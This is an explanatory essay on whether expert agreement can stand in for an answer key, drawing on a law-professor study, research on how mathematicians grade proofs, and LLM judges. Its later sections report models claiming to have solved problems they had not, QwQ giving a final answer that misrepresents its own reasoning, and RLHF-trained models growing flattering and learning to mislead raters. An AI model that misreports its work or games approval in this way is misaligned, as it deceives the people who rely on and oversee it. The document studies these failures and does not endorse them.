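The Polish committee graded judgments that it could check against the law. For many legal questions, there is much less to check an answer against. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) propose that agreement among experts can replace an answer key in such cases. In their experiment, contract law professors compared answers without knowing who had written them, and preferred an AI's answer to a colleague's about three-quarters of the time.

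### Forty questions from office hours

The sixteen participating professors came from 14 American law schools and all taught from the same casebook, a textbook built around court decisions. They submitted questions that first-year students typically ask after class, and the researchers chose 40, split evenly among questions about a particular case or statute, a legal concept, how the law applies to invented facts, and the reasons for a rule. Each professor then answered ten questions that colleagues had submitted. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40. NotebookLM could consult the casebook.

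The professors then made 2,918 comparisons, each time choosing which of two answers they would rather give a student, considering clarity, accuracy and usefulness for teaching. They could also flag an answer as so poor that it would harm learning. Some pairs contained two AI answers, but the win rates below come from pairs with one AI answer and one professor's.

| | AI answers | Professors' answers |
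|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won | 75.33% | 24.67% |
| Lowest and highest win rate | 74.75% and 75.92% | 2.96% and 51.15% |
| Average rate of harm flags | 3.53% | 12.06% |
| Lowest and highest rate of harm flags | 3.41% and 3.64% | 1.00% and 39.75% |

All sixteen professors preferred the AI answers overall, though one did so in only 56% of comparisons. The best professor's answers won about as often as they lost.

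### Agreement in place of an answer key

As with law exams, lawyers can disagree about who should win a case and still agree on which side argued it better. If professors who can't see each other's choices, and don't know where the answers came from, still tend to choose the same ones, the best explanation may be that they share a standard. An answer that does well by that standard is then a good answer, because on an unsettled question there may be nothing else to get right. In Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study*, study co-author Sarath Sanga calls this the "latent professional standard" and says the AI met it.

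This is a good argument. Someone who thinks it was wrong for them to prefer an AI's explanation of a policy question has to say what the professors missed, and the obvious way to defend that objection is to persuade other lawyers.

But the argument applies to fewer of the questions than it seems to. The professors labeled 24 of the 40 as having a clear answer. One asks whether a contract exists if a seller says the buyer can accept only by skywriting, and the buyer accepts by telegram instead. The professors labeled only ten as unclear because the law is vague, missing or conflicting. One asks whether an aunt has made a binding contract by promising to pay her nephew if he quits his part-time job. The researchers could have had someone mark each answer to the 24 clear questions right or wrong, then checked whether the professors' preferences matched the marks. They deliberately measured preference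 instead, so the study can't show how often professors preferred a wrong answer to a right one.

### Testing for a shared standard

Even if the professors shared only a preference for AI answers, they would agree with each other fairly often. Salinas and colleagues therefore compared the professors' agreement with what they describe as the lowest possible, given the share of votes that went to the AI. They used only pairs that compared an answer from Gemini with one from a professor. Agreement was generally well above this minimum, which they take as evidence of a shared standard.

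Unfortunately, this comparison can't support that conclusion. The researchers calculated the minimum for each pair of answers from the same votes as the agreement itself, so agreement can never fall below it. About four professors judged each pair on average, and four people can split in only three ways:

| Votes | Agreement between any two of the four | The paper's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 100% | 100% |
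| 3 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 to 2 | 33% | 0% |

Four professors can exceed the minimum only by splitting evenly, which is the most they can disagree. Four people tossing coins would also appear to share a standard, because they would agree 50% of the time on average and the average minimum is 37.5%.

It is better to compare the professors with chance, as kappa does. Gemini won about 76% of its comparisons with professors. Two people who each picked Gemini's answer 76% of the time at random would agree about 63.5% of the time (0.76 × 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.24). The professors agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on questions about cases and statutes, and 65% on the other two kinds. For policy questions, that gives

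kappa = (0.77 − 0.635) / (1 − 0.635) = 0.37

For the other three kinds of question, kappa is about 0.1 or less. These are rough estimates from rounded averages, and lopsided votes lower kappa. Still, they suggest the professors agreed that the AI usually wrote the better answer, but mostly did not agree on when a colleague had done better.

Some better evidence of a common standard is that professors were more likely to choose a colleague's answer over the AI's if the other judges also thought highly of that colleague's answers. A general liking for AI can't explain this, but it could reflect shared taste as well as shared legal judgment. The 17 professors who graded contract law answers in 1968 agreed closely as a group, but their average grades also followed length and handwriting. Agreement in the new study was highest on policy questions, which depend least on settled law, so that agreement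 probably did not come mainly from spotting legal errors.

The standard also comes from only 16 professors. The researchers invited all 60 who had recently taught from the casebook, and those who took part came disproportionately from top-ranked schools. They appear to be co-authors, since the paper's author list includes exactly 16 professors from 14 law schools other than Stanford. That doesn't seem to have biased the result toward AI. Julian Nyarko, who led the study, says in Stanford Law School's *When AI Outperforms Law Professors* that many participants had not expected the models to come anywhere close to professors.

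In *The Uncomfortable Lesson of "Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers"*, Wally Boston accepts that a shared standard exists but worries about relying on it. Law depends on disagreement, and some of the best teaching comes from professors who reject the usual way of framing a question. A model that reliably gives the answer most professors like could make legal education more uniform. This matters more for a student who asks why a rule exists than for one who asks whether a counteroffer ends the original offer.

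The researchers also used an LLM judge, Llama-4 Maverick, to compare answers from nine more AI systems with the professors' answers. Every system beat the professors on average, and Claude Opus 4.7 came first. In validation, the judge matched the professors' majority choice about as often as the most typical professor did. But on pairs with one AI answer and one professor's answer, a judge that always chose the AI would also match the majority most of the time. That agreement is therefore weak support for using the judge to rank one AI above another. A judge that follows the professors' choices will also reproduce any taste they share.

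### How much the writing explains

Salinas and colleagues tested whether the professors simply liked the way the AI wrote. They measured seven features of each answer from its words and sentences, without considering what it meant, and used the differences between two answers to predict which one would win. The coefficients they report imply the following chances for an answer that is one standard deviation higher than its rival on one feature and equal on the rest:

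| Feature | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Length | 65% |
| Confident tone | 51% |
| Nuance | 50% |
| Structure | 50% |
| References to legal authority | 49% |
| Ease of reading | 43% |
| Teaching support, such as questions to the student | 41% |

The middle four are not statistically different from 50%, so there is no sign that a confident tone or a tidy structure swayed the professors, at least as the researchers measured them. The professors did tend to choose answers that were longer and harder to read, and that asked the student fewer questions. The preference for fewer questions is odd for answers meant to teach, because research on tutoring recommends helping students work things out for themselves.

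The AI also won consistently more often than the seven features predicted. Salinas and colleagues conclude that the features explain only part of its advantage and that the content of the answers plausibly explains the rest. They don't estimate how much the features explain.

Content is a plausible explanation, but the test can rule out only the features it measured. Professors might also prefer an AI answer because it has no typing errors, flows smoothly, or puts its points in a familiar order. The measured features are also crude. For example, counting nuanced words misses careful distinctions made in plain language, so some of the effect of nuance will be attributed to something else. Counting legal references doesn't distinguish real cases from invented ones.

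Length, though, may partly reflect content, as in the earlier studies of law grading. Nyarko's impression was that the AI answers were often more complete, covering unusual cases and exceptions to exceptions, while the professors went straight to the point. If that extra material was correct and useful, an analysis that treats length as style underrates the AI answers.

### Three minutes and no research

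The study's conditions made it hard for the professors to give complete answers. The researchers asked them to write each answer in no more than three minutes and to avoid research if they could. The models had to keep to a similar length, based on sample answers the professors had written earlier. But the researchers told the models to write at least 50 words and ideally about 90, while about a quarter of the samples were 50 words or shorter.

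This is realistic for office hours, when a professor may have a line of students waiting. The study is therefore a fair test of whether a student would get a better short answer from an AI than from a busy professor, but a poor test of who understands contract law better. Boston points out that in person, a professor can give a brief answer and see whether the student looks confused.

The time limit probably doesn't explain the whole result. One professor roughly tied with the AI under the same conditions. The result also hardly changed when the researchers left out answers on topics the professor did not teach or had needed to look up, although this removed only 14 of the 153 answers.

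Each comparison was also quick, taking about 45 seconds in trial runs, roughly long enough to read two 90-word answers once. Professors who teach this material every year could spot many mistakes in that time, especially since they saw all the pairs for a question together. They would be less likely to notice that an answer had slightly misdescribed a case.

### What the harm flags show

The flags are the closest the study comes to a check on errors, and professors flagged AI answers much less often. On average, 12.06% of the professors who saw a colleague's answer flagged it as harmful, compared with 3.53% for an AI answer. The confidence intervals (9.0% to 15.1% and 2.4% to 4.6%) don't overlap.

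A flag doesn't necessarily mean that the answer got the law wrong. The button read "Low Quality: Harms student learning", so a professor might have used it for an answer that was correct but too short to help. The flags also recorded only the problems that professors noticed. If fluent writing hides mistakes, professors will have missed more of them in the AI answers.

That effect would have to be large to reverse the result. If AI answers were harmful as often as colleagues' answers, professors would have to have recognized harmful AI answers less than 30% as often as harmful answers from colleagues (3.53 / 12.06 = 0.29). This is possible, since seriously flawed judgments at first seemed valid to the Polish committee's members. It is less likely for 90-word answers on basic contract law, so the AI answers probably contained fewer serious problems than the professors' hurried ones.

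Four law professors were more critical of AI tutors in an earlier study. They call accuracy a critical challenge in their abstract, which appears in TaxProf Blog's *Can AI Hold Office Hours?*. According to *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Embed ChatGPT Into College Students' Lives* (2025), the professors gave a patent law casebook to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked dozens of questions about it. All three models made significant legal errors that could harm learning.

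The two studies don't directly conflict. The patent study used older models on a different subject and looked for errors, while Salinas and colleagues asked for preferences. Earlier studies of this kind often had no human answers for comparison, and the 12% flag rate suggests why that comparison matters. An AI tutor that sometimes makes harmful mistakes may still be safer than a professor who has three minutes to answer.

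Errors are harder to spot in longer documents. Nyarko describes having Claude Opus draft a company charter from a summary of an investment deal. The draft looked fine to Nyarko, who teaches contracts, but a colleague who specializes in venture financing called it trash. Nyarko's team then worked for about a week, giving the model standard industry templates and a more structured procedure, and several specialists thought the resulting drafts were very good. The trial was informal, but it suggests that raters need expertise in the exact type of document they are judging.

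### Claims that anyone can look up

Expert agreement is a poor substitute for looking up the answer. One of the 40 questions asks which provision of the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, covers promissory estoppel (the rule that can make a promise binding because someone relied on it). The correct answer is section 90, no matter how many professors might prefer a response that gives a different number.

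Checking that a cited case exists takes a minute in a legal database, and checking that it says what the answer claims requires reading it. How much the case helps the legal argument is often a matter of judgment, and the argument for expert agreement applies only to this last question. Salinas and colleagues told NotebookLM not to cite cases from outside the casebook but gave Gemini no such instruction, and they don't report checking either system's citations. Invented cases were probably rare in short answers about famous cases, but a preference vote would not reliably reveal them.

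*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, measured these errors in other AI tools, from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, that retrieve real legal documents before they answer. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, meaning they misstated the law or cited a source that did not support the claim.

Those tests took place in 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often current tools make such errors. Law schools still treat invented citations as a serious problem in 2026. ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds* notes that Berkeley's law school had recently restricted AI use in assignments and exams. According to LawFuel's *Berkeley Law's AI Crackdown vs. Reality* (2026), the school lets students find cases with AI but presumes they cheated if a case doesn't exist. LawFuel contrasts this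 with the legal profession's expectation that lawyers use such tools competently and supervise them. Under either approach, someone has to check the case, however well the argument reads.

Future studies could do the same by having a research assistant check every citation and tell the professors which ones failed before they compare the answers. Their votes would still measure the quality of the argument, but an answer could no longer win by citing a case that doesn't support it.

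### When lawyers think an AI wrote it

The professors didn't know which answers came from an AI, which probably affected their ratings. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024) asked 75 lawyers and law students to rate the correctness and language quality of legal documents labeled as written by either a person or an AI. Participants clearly preferred the documents they believed a person had written, even though most of them expected AI to generate legal documents automatically in the future.

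Whether a document is legally correct doesn't depend on who wrote it, so a rating of correctness that changes with the label partly reflects the rater's opinion of AI. Harasta and colleagues worry that a judge might reject a valid claim because an AI drafted the complaint. Their finding also means that scores from lawyers who know they are grading an AI may be too low, and that comparing them with scores from a blind study could make one model look worse than another only because its graders knew. Lawyers' attitudes may have changed since 2024, so it is unclear how large a correction such scores would need now.

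Blinding removed this problem from the study only if the professors couldn't recognize the AI's style. The researchers deleted sentences where a model said it was an AI, and Nyarko says that none of the professors reported recognizing the AI answers. But the researchers didn't ask them to guess the source of each answer, which would have been a simple check. If some professors did recognize the AI and marked it down, 75% understates its advantage.

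## Convincing proofs and correct proofs in mathematics

Mathematics is a stricter test of expert ratings than law. On many legal questions, nobody can show that law professors who preferred one answer chose the worse one. A proof consists entirely of reasoning, so grading a proof is process grading, but each step either follows from the earlier ones or it doesn't. If a grader misjudges a proof, another mathematician can usually demonstrate the mistake.

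The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime (a number divisible only by 1 and itself) for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Someone could therefore support the false claim that it always gives a prime with forty correct calculations. Similarly, the model made four true statements about the man with the swollen knee and reached a wrong conclusion. The claim about primes is easier to refute, because anyone who can multiply can do it, whereas a doctor needs a fluid sample to find the model's error.

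### When mathematicians disagree about a proof

*On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019) found a strong consensus among mathematicians that typical proofs are valid. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that more than 98% of the mathematicians in that study accepted each of two typical proofs, and more than 98% rejected an argument that only checked examples. But 62% accepted a proof that relied on a computer, and 39% accepted one that relied on a picture.

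Mathematicians can disagree about even short undergraduate proofs. For *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock showed six proofs to 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students. The mathematicians reliably rejected the three with clear mistakes, and the students did not. The mathematicians disagreed about the other three, splitting six to six on one. One mathematician complained that this proof gave no definition of the exponential function. Another thought it was "probably valid" but left a lot of assumptions unstated.

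A split like this could mean that half of the experts missed a mistake, or that they disagree about how much a proof may leave out. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, offer some evidence for different standards. They asked 109 mathematicians about a single calculus proof and again found substantial disagreement. Most of those who had accepted the proof did not change their minds after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised. If they had overlooked the problem, more should have changed their verdict. Some may have been reluctant to back down, but applied mathematicians were also more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof, which fits a difference in standards.

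Whether a reader judges a proof valid depends partly on how much detail they expect. This makes gaps especially hard to judge in AI proofs. When a mathematician skips a step as obvious, a colleague can usually assume the author could fill it in, but a model may skip the same step because it has no argument for it.

People with less training pay more attention to how a proof looks. Weber (2008) describes an earlier study in which future elementary school teachers often accepted a proof more for its form than its content. Inglis and Alcock cite another in which school pupils expected algebraic arguments to get the best marks even when the algebra was nonsense. In Inglis and Alcock's own experiment, students spent 55% of their reading time on formulas, compared with 45% for mathematicians, who spent more time on the words between the formulas, which contain most of the logic.

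In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs* (2016), professors also agreed that notation, layout and grammar should carry little weight in grading. Their scores still differed by at least 3 points on more than half of the seven proofs they graded.

### What a famous name adds

In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos asked 190 research mathematicians to rate how persuasive they found an argument, from 0 to 100. Some, chosen at random, saw the author's name. A visual argument by J. E. Littlewood, a famous analyst, scored 17 points higher with his name on it. An informal argument by Timothy Gowers, another famous mathematician, scored about 8 points higher with his name in a group that also included students. But naming the author did not significantly raise the ratings of a formal textbook proof or, in a follow-up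 experiment, a harder formal proof by George Pólya.

Inglis and Mejia-Ramos suggest that an author's name matters only when the argument leaves the reader in doubt. The formal proofs were short enough to check in full, so readers didn't need to rely on the author. Reputation probably matters more for long research proofs, because few readers can check every step. In *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos surveyed 118 mathematicians, and 83% agreed that it is not uncommon for them to be very confident in a proof published in a journal because they trust the author. Of 54 mathematicians with experience as referees, 39% said that this also happens when they review a manuscript, and 41% said it does not.

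Trusting a good author is often sensible. One mathematician told Weber that an odd step in a friend's proof was a reason to work harder at understanding it, but that with a student's proof they were "less inclined to work through things that strike me as odd". This kind of trust can mislead readers of AI proofs, because they may also infer expertise from professional prose, which a language model can produce even when its argument is wrong.

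Words can make an argument more convincing even when they add little to it. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009), in *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics*, found that a picture persuaded mathematicians significantly more when it came with text that described it but did not prove the claim. The description may have helped some of them understand the picture.

### Grading AI proofs in 2025

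The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has six problems, each worth 7 points and requiring a full proof. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had eleven models attempt each of the 2025 problems four times. Four former olympiad contestants and finalists for national teams graded the proofs, two per problem. The best model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 from May 2025, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Seven of the eleven scored below 5%.

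Those scores are now only of historical interest, but how the models failed still matters to anyone who grades proofs. Human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed to have solved it, so graders had to find the mistake in a proof presented as finished.

Petrov and colleagues also had LLMs grade the solutions, using the marking scheme and a correct solution as guides. OpenAI's o3-mini gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points, compared with 0.9 from the experts. It gave its highest average, 23.8, to a model called QwQ, which received 1.2 from the experts. Gemini's Flash-Thinking received slightly more from the experts, 1.8, but only 10.5 from o3-mini. Petrov and colleagues suspect that o3-mini favored QwQ because its solutions were simple, while Flash-Thinking often put several attempts into one answer. If so, o3-mini was giving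 points to readable imitations of proofs, since nearly all of these solutions were wrong.

QwQ also gave a final answer that misrepresented its work. Asked which whole numbers have a certain property, it worked out that all even numbers do, but gave 2 as its final answer. The researchers attribute this to training that checks for a single boxed answer.

Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. Thirteen judges, all with experience at or near the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, marked 5,062 AI proofs as correct or incorrect. Two judges marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. Judges accepted about 43% of all the proofs, so two people guessing at that rate would agree about 51% of the time (0.43 × 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57). That gives

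kappa = (0.904 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.80

This figure is rough because the proofs with two judges may have been easier or harder than the rest. But it is well above the 0.47 to 0.70 that two physicians reached when they marked GPT-4V's explanations.

The judges used written rules about how much a correct proof could leave out. Most of their remaining disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. Clear rules therefore seem to have prevented many disputes about standards like those that divided the 109 mathematicians.

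Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each is wrong with probability p, independently of the other,

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

and p is about 0.05. The weak point is the assumption of independence. A subtle error that fools one judge is more likely than most to fool another, and the two will then agree. If 4 in every 100 proofs contained an error that neither judge could see, the judges could still agree 90.4% of the time, but each would be wrong about 9% of the time.

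The study also had judges check the proofs behind correct final answers, to measure how many flaws go undetected when only the final answer is graded. Requiring a valid proof lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%. Physicians found flaws behind 35.5% of GPT-4V's right answers, but some were as minor as a miscounted scan, whereas the flaws in the proofs were serious enough for a judge to reject the whole argument.

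Models have become much better at proofs since then. In a 2026 benchmark of 382 competition problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol gave the right answer with a complete argument 93.4% of the time. By late 2026, AI systems had proved research results that had been open for decades. Graders now see far fewer bad proofs from the best models, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

### A proof that earns three points out of seven

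*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) presents an automatic grader called ProofGrader. To test it, five experts scored 435 AI proofs from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme for each problem. The scheme for the second problem of the 2025 USAMO shows how a plausible proof can lose most of its points.

The problem concerns a polynomial P with distinct, nonzero roots. Every polynomial of a certain lower degree that divides P lacks at least one term, as x² − 1 lacks an x term. Contestants must prove that at least one root of P is not real.

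The reference solution assumes that all the roots are real and derives a contradiction. After simplifying the problem, it removes one root of P at a time, which gives several shorter polynomials, each with a missing term. There are more of these polynomials than places where a term can be missing, so two of them must be missing the same term. Some algebra then shows that removing both of the corresponding roots leaves a polynomial with two missing terms in a row. Such a polynomial cannot have roots that are all real and different, which contradicts the assumption.

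A shorter proof starts in the same way and shows that two of the polynomials are missing the same term. It continues, "A polynomial with a missing term cannot have only real roots. This contradicts our assumption, so P has a root that is not real." The argument reads well and its first half is correct, but the claim about missing terms is false. The polynomial x² − 1 has a missing term, and both its roots, 1 and −1, are real. The proof needed to show that two terms in a row were missing, and it did not.

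The marking scheme gives 1 point for the simplification, 2 for the shared missing term, 2 for the two missing terms in a row and 2 for proving that these rule out distinct real roots. The flawed proof gets at most 3. Outcome grading would not detect the mistake, because the problem states the conclusion that the contestant has to prove.

For the 41% of proofs that more than one expert scored, the scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. That is good agreement, although two scores on a scale with only eight values will sometimes be that close by chance.

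LLM judges scored proofs much too high when they had to decide for themselves what a proof needed. The table shows the average number of points by which four of these judges exceeded the experts' scores.

| LLM judge | Given only the problem and the proof | Also given a marking scheme and reference solution |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.50 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.58 | 0.73 |
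| GPT-4o | 2.61 | 1.82 |

The LLM judge in the MedThink-Bench study had the same weakness. It gave every medical model a high score when it didn't have the physicians' list of necessary steps. Even with the extra material, o3 scored some proofs too high and others too low, so its individual scores were off by almost a point on average.

### Planting errors in correct proofs

The lawyers who compared legal answers in *JudgmentBench* were not given any with planted errors, so the study could not show whether they would have noticed one. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of test in mathematics. It inserted mistakes into correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems, such as using a theorem without justifying it, that were meant to cost a certain number of points. Two experts graded 48 of these solutions. They gave the same grade 58%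 of the time and were within one point 85% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.76. None of the 20 models tested did as well.

The team also had a language model plant errors in proofs to match a target grade. On a sample of 50 proofs, the experts' grades exactly matched the target 67% of the time and were within one point 83% of the time. This is fairly direct evidence that expert grades follow the quality of the reasoning. The faulty proofs still resembled correct ones in most respects, so graders who went by appearance would have given most of them high marks. Some mismatches may have occurred because the model planted an error that was more or less serious than intended.

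Graders who work from a marking scheme know what to look for, so the results are weaker evidence of how a mathematician would judge an unfamiliar proof without a scheme.

LLM judges are better at judging whether a proof is correct than at deciding how many points to deduct for a subtle mistake. In the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 matched the human verdict 90.8% of the time, about as often as a second human judge did.

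### Rating style with and without the wrong proofs

Two correct proofs of the same theorem can differ greatly in quality. For example, one might require pages of calculation and the other a single clever idea. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) introduces ProofRank, a benchmark that compares models on such differences. One measure is computational ease, meaning how well a proof avoids tedious calculation. An LLM judge sees two proofs of the same problem and picks the better one on that measure. The benchmark compares two models only on problems that both solved correctly.

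Each model gets a rating based on these comparisons. The chance that one model beats another depends on d, its rating minus the other's:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/400))

Petrov and colleagues also calculated the ratings with the wrong proofs included, to see how the restriction to correct proofs affects the ratings. Here are the computational ease ratings for GPT-5.6-Sol, which solved 93.4% of the problems, and Step-3.5-Flash, which solved 34.3%.

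| | Correct proofs only | All proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 1609 | 1233 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 1151 | 1477 |
| Difference d for Step-3.5-Flash | −458 | +244 |
| Chance that Step-3.5-Flash wins | 24% | 65% |

The formula gives the weaker model a win probability of 1 / (1 + e^1.145), or 0.24, for correct proofs and 1 / (1 + e^−0.61), or 0.65, for all proofs. The model goes from losing about three comparisons in four to winning about two in three, although its proofs are the same.

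Step-3.5-Flash solved only about a third of the problems, so at least two-thirds of its unfiltered comparisons with GPT-5.6-Sol contain a wrong proof. To win 65% overall, it would have to win more than 80% of those comparisons. This estimate is rough because the ratings combine results against all the models, but it fits what the researchers saw when they read the proofs. When Step-3.5-Flash failed, it often gave a high-level argument that was wrong but easy to follow.

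The same thing happened across the benchmark. On the four measures that the team recalculated, ratings fell in 18 of 20 cases for the five most accurate models and rose in 26 of 32 for the other eight. The researchers saw similar trends when they required a correct final answer but allowed gaps in the argument, so an answer key alone would not have fixed the problem.

The judge was a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, not a mathematician. It agreed with human annotators on computational ease about 82% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (84%), but those annotators were three of the paper's own authors. The judge may have answered correctly even when it preferred a wrong proof, because it had to say which proof involved less calculation, and a proof that skips the hard part does involve less. Its choice therefore doesn't show that the mathematics is better. Whether mathematicians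 would rate the wrong proofs the same way is untested.

A language model also decided which proofs counted as correct. On a sample of 200, it was right 93.5% of the time. In ten of its 13 errors, it accepted a proof that left out an important step, so the filtered ratings still include some incomplete proofs.

Asking models for a better style can make their proofs worse. When the team told models to be as brief as possible, the typical model's accuracy fell by 10.9 percentage points, because models skipped important steps or asserted them without proof. Developers who train models to write readable solutions have to watch for the same problem.

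### Ten questions from unpublished research

Research mathematics has no marking schemes, and sometimes only a few people can follow a new proof. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set up an exercise called First Proof to test AI systems on such mathematics. They posted ten questions from their own research that they had answered but not published, and kept the answers encrypted for about a week while others tried the questions with AI.

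OpenAI first believed that its model's proof for the second question was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and further analysis from other mathematicians. Google DeepMind reported that its system Aletheia had solved six of the ten questions, as judged by a majority of the experts it consulted. The experts were unanimous on five and divided on the sixth.

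Ten questions are too few to estimate how often experts wrongly accept AI proofs. But OpenAI's reversal shows that capable people can miss an error in research mathematics on a first reading, as the Polish appeals committee did with the AI judgments.

A majority vote also means something different in mathematics than in law. If five of eight lawyers find an argument about an unsettled question persuasive, there may be nothing more to learn about who is right. When three of eight mathematicians do not accept a proof, either someone can answer their objection or they have found a gap. Majority vote is a reasonable way to report results on a deadline, but the mathematicians still have to resolve the disagreement.

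### What a computer can check

A proof assistant is a program that checks whether every step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. The author has to write the proof in a formal language, such as Lean. The author's fame and the elegance of the prose don't affect the result, so if the program accepts the proof, nobody has to rely on a reader's impression of it. The flawed proof about polynomials would fail because it would have to include a proof that a missing term rules out real roots, and no such proof exists.

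In 2025, AI systems could solve far fewer problems with formal proofs, which a computer can check, than with ordinary ones. On a set of university competition problems, Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved four times as many in ordinary language as the best formal system did in Lean. Ma and colleagues also warned that automatic translation from ordinary proofs into formal ones was unreliable. The gap has since narrowed, and some of the research theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 have computer-checked proofs.

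A proof assistant cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. The first problem of the 2025 USAMO asks for a proof that there is some number N such that, for every odd n greater than N, certain digits are all greater than d. The same N has to work for every larger odd number, which makes the problem hard. A careless translation might be that for every odd n there is some N such that, if n is greater than N, the digits are all greater than d. N can then be different for each n, so one can choose N = n, and since no number is greater than itself, there is nothing left to prove. Lean would correctly accept a very short proof of this statement, but that would prove nothing about the digits.

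Someone who understands the problem therefore has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with what the author meant. This still relies on human judgment, and a wrong statement can look right. But the statement is usually far shorter than the proof, so an expert can examine it much more closely.

A proof that has been checked can still be hard to understand. In the survey Weber and colleagues describe, 74% of the 118 mathematicians said they sometimes read a published proof to understand it better, without checking that it is correct. A proof that passes Lean's check may be too long or badly organized to help them. Once a computer has settled whether a proof is correct, it makes sense to ask mathematicians how clear or useful they find it, because the rating is supposed to measure their experience as readers.

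Judgments of proofs may depend on who makes them. When the three ProofRank authors compared proofs for elegance, they agreed with each other 89% of the time, but an outside annotator agreed with them only 73% of the time. The outside annotator judged only 22 pairs, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

### When the experts' solution is wrong

Most calculations in theoretical physics have no computer-checked version, so graders compare a model's answer with an expert's. If the expert made mistakes in two of 50 long calculations, a model that got all 50 right would score only 48.

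An expert who disagrees with a strong model should therefore check both solutions before marking the model wrong. But checking only the disagreements biases the model's score upward, because it can reveal the expert's mistakes but not the answers where the model and the expert made the same mistake. A fair check would also include a random sample of the answers graders marked right.

Petrov and colleagues tested ProofRank's correctness filter by comparing its judgments with GPT-5.4's on 200 sampled proofs. The two models agreed on 91.5% of them, and the researchers read only the 17 proofs on which the models disagreed. They found that the filter was right about four of those, which raised its score to 93.5%, but they did not count any errors that both models made.

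## What happens when models are trained on readers' ratings

In the studies described so far, raters judged answers from models that had not been trained on their ratings. Developers also use ratings to train models, which then produce more of whatever raters like. Ratings that distinguish right answers from wrong ones fairly well before this training can be much worse at it afterwards.

### How approval can rise without accuracy

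The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers or pick the better of two, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments. They then adjust the first model to get higher scores from the reward model. A wrong answer that raters tend to accept therefore gets about as high a score as a right one.

Suppose a model answers 200 medical questions and gets 100 right. Physicians accept 80 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. Training then makes the wrong answers more convincing, so the physicians accept 55 of them, but the model still gets only 100 right.

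| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| Approval rate | 110 / 200 = **55%** | 135 / 200 = **67.5%** |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 30 / 110 = **27%** | 55 / 135 = **41%** |

A developer who saw only the approval rate might think the model had become much more accurate. If the physicians still accepted 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the model would need to get 75% of the questions right to reach a 67.5% approval rate. But at the new acceptance rates, even a model that got every question wrong would get a 55% approval rate, the same as the original model's.

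A model that diagnosed gout in the man with the infected knee could raise its rating in two ways. It could learn to recognize the infection, or it could keep the gout diagnosis and add that infection is unlikely because he has no wound near the knee. Training on approval rewards both changes, and the second is probably easier to learn.

Choosing between finished models by approval can also favor the less accurate one. If physicians accept 80% of a model's right answers but only 10% of its wrong ones, because its mistakes are obvious, a model that gets 60% of the questions right has an approval rate of 52%. A developer who chose by approval would reject it for a model that is right only half the time but has a higher approval rate.

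Real raters also have preferences that training can exploit. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering.

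### Readers before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran the first direct test of whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They used two tasks with known answers:

- **Reading.** A model read a question about a long passage, chose between two options and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people from the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which option was right. They could consult the passage.
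- **Programming.** A model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on tests of their own.

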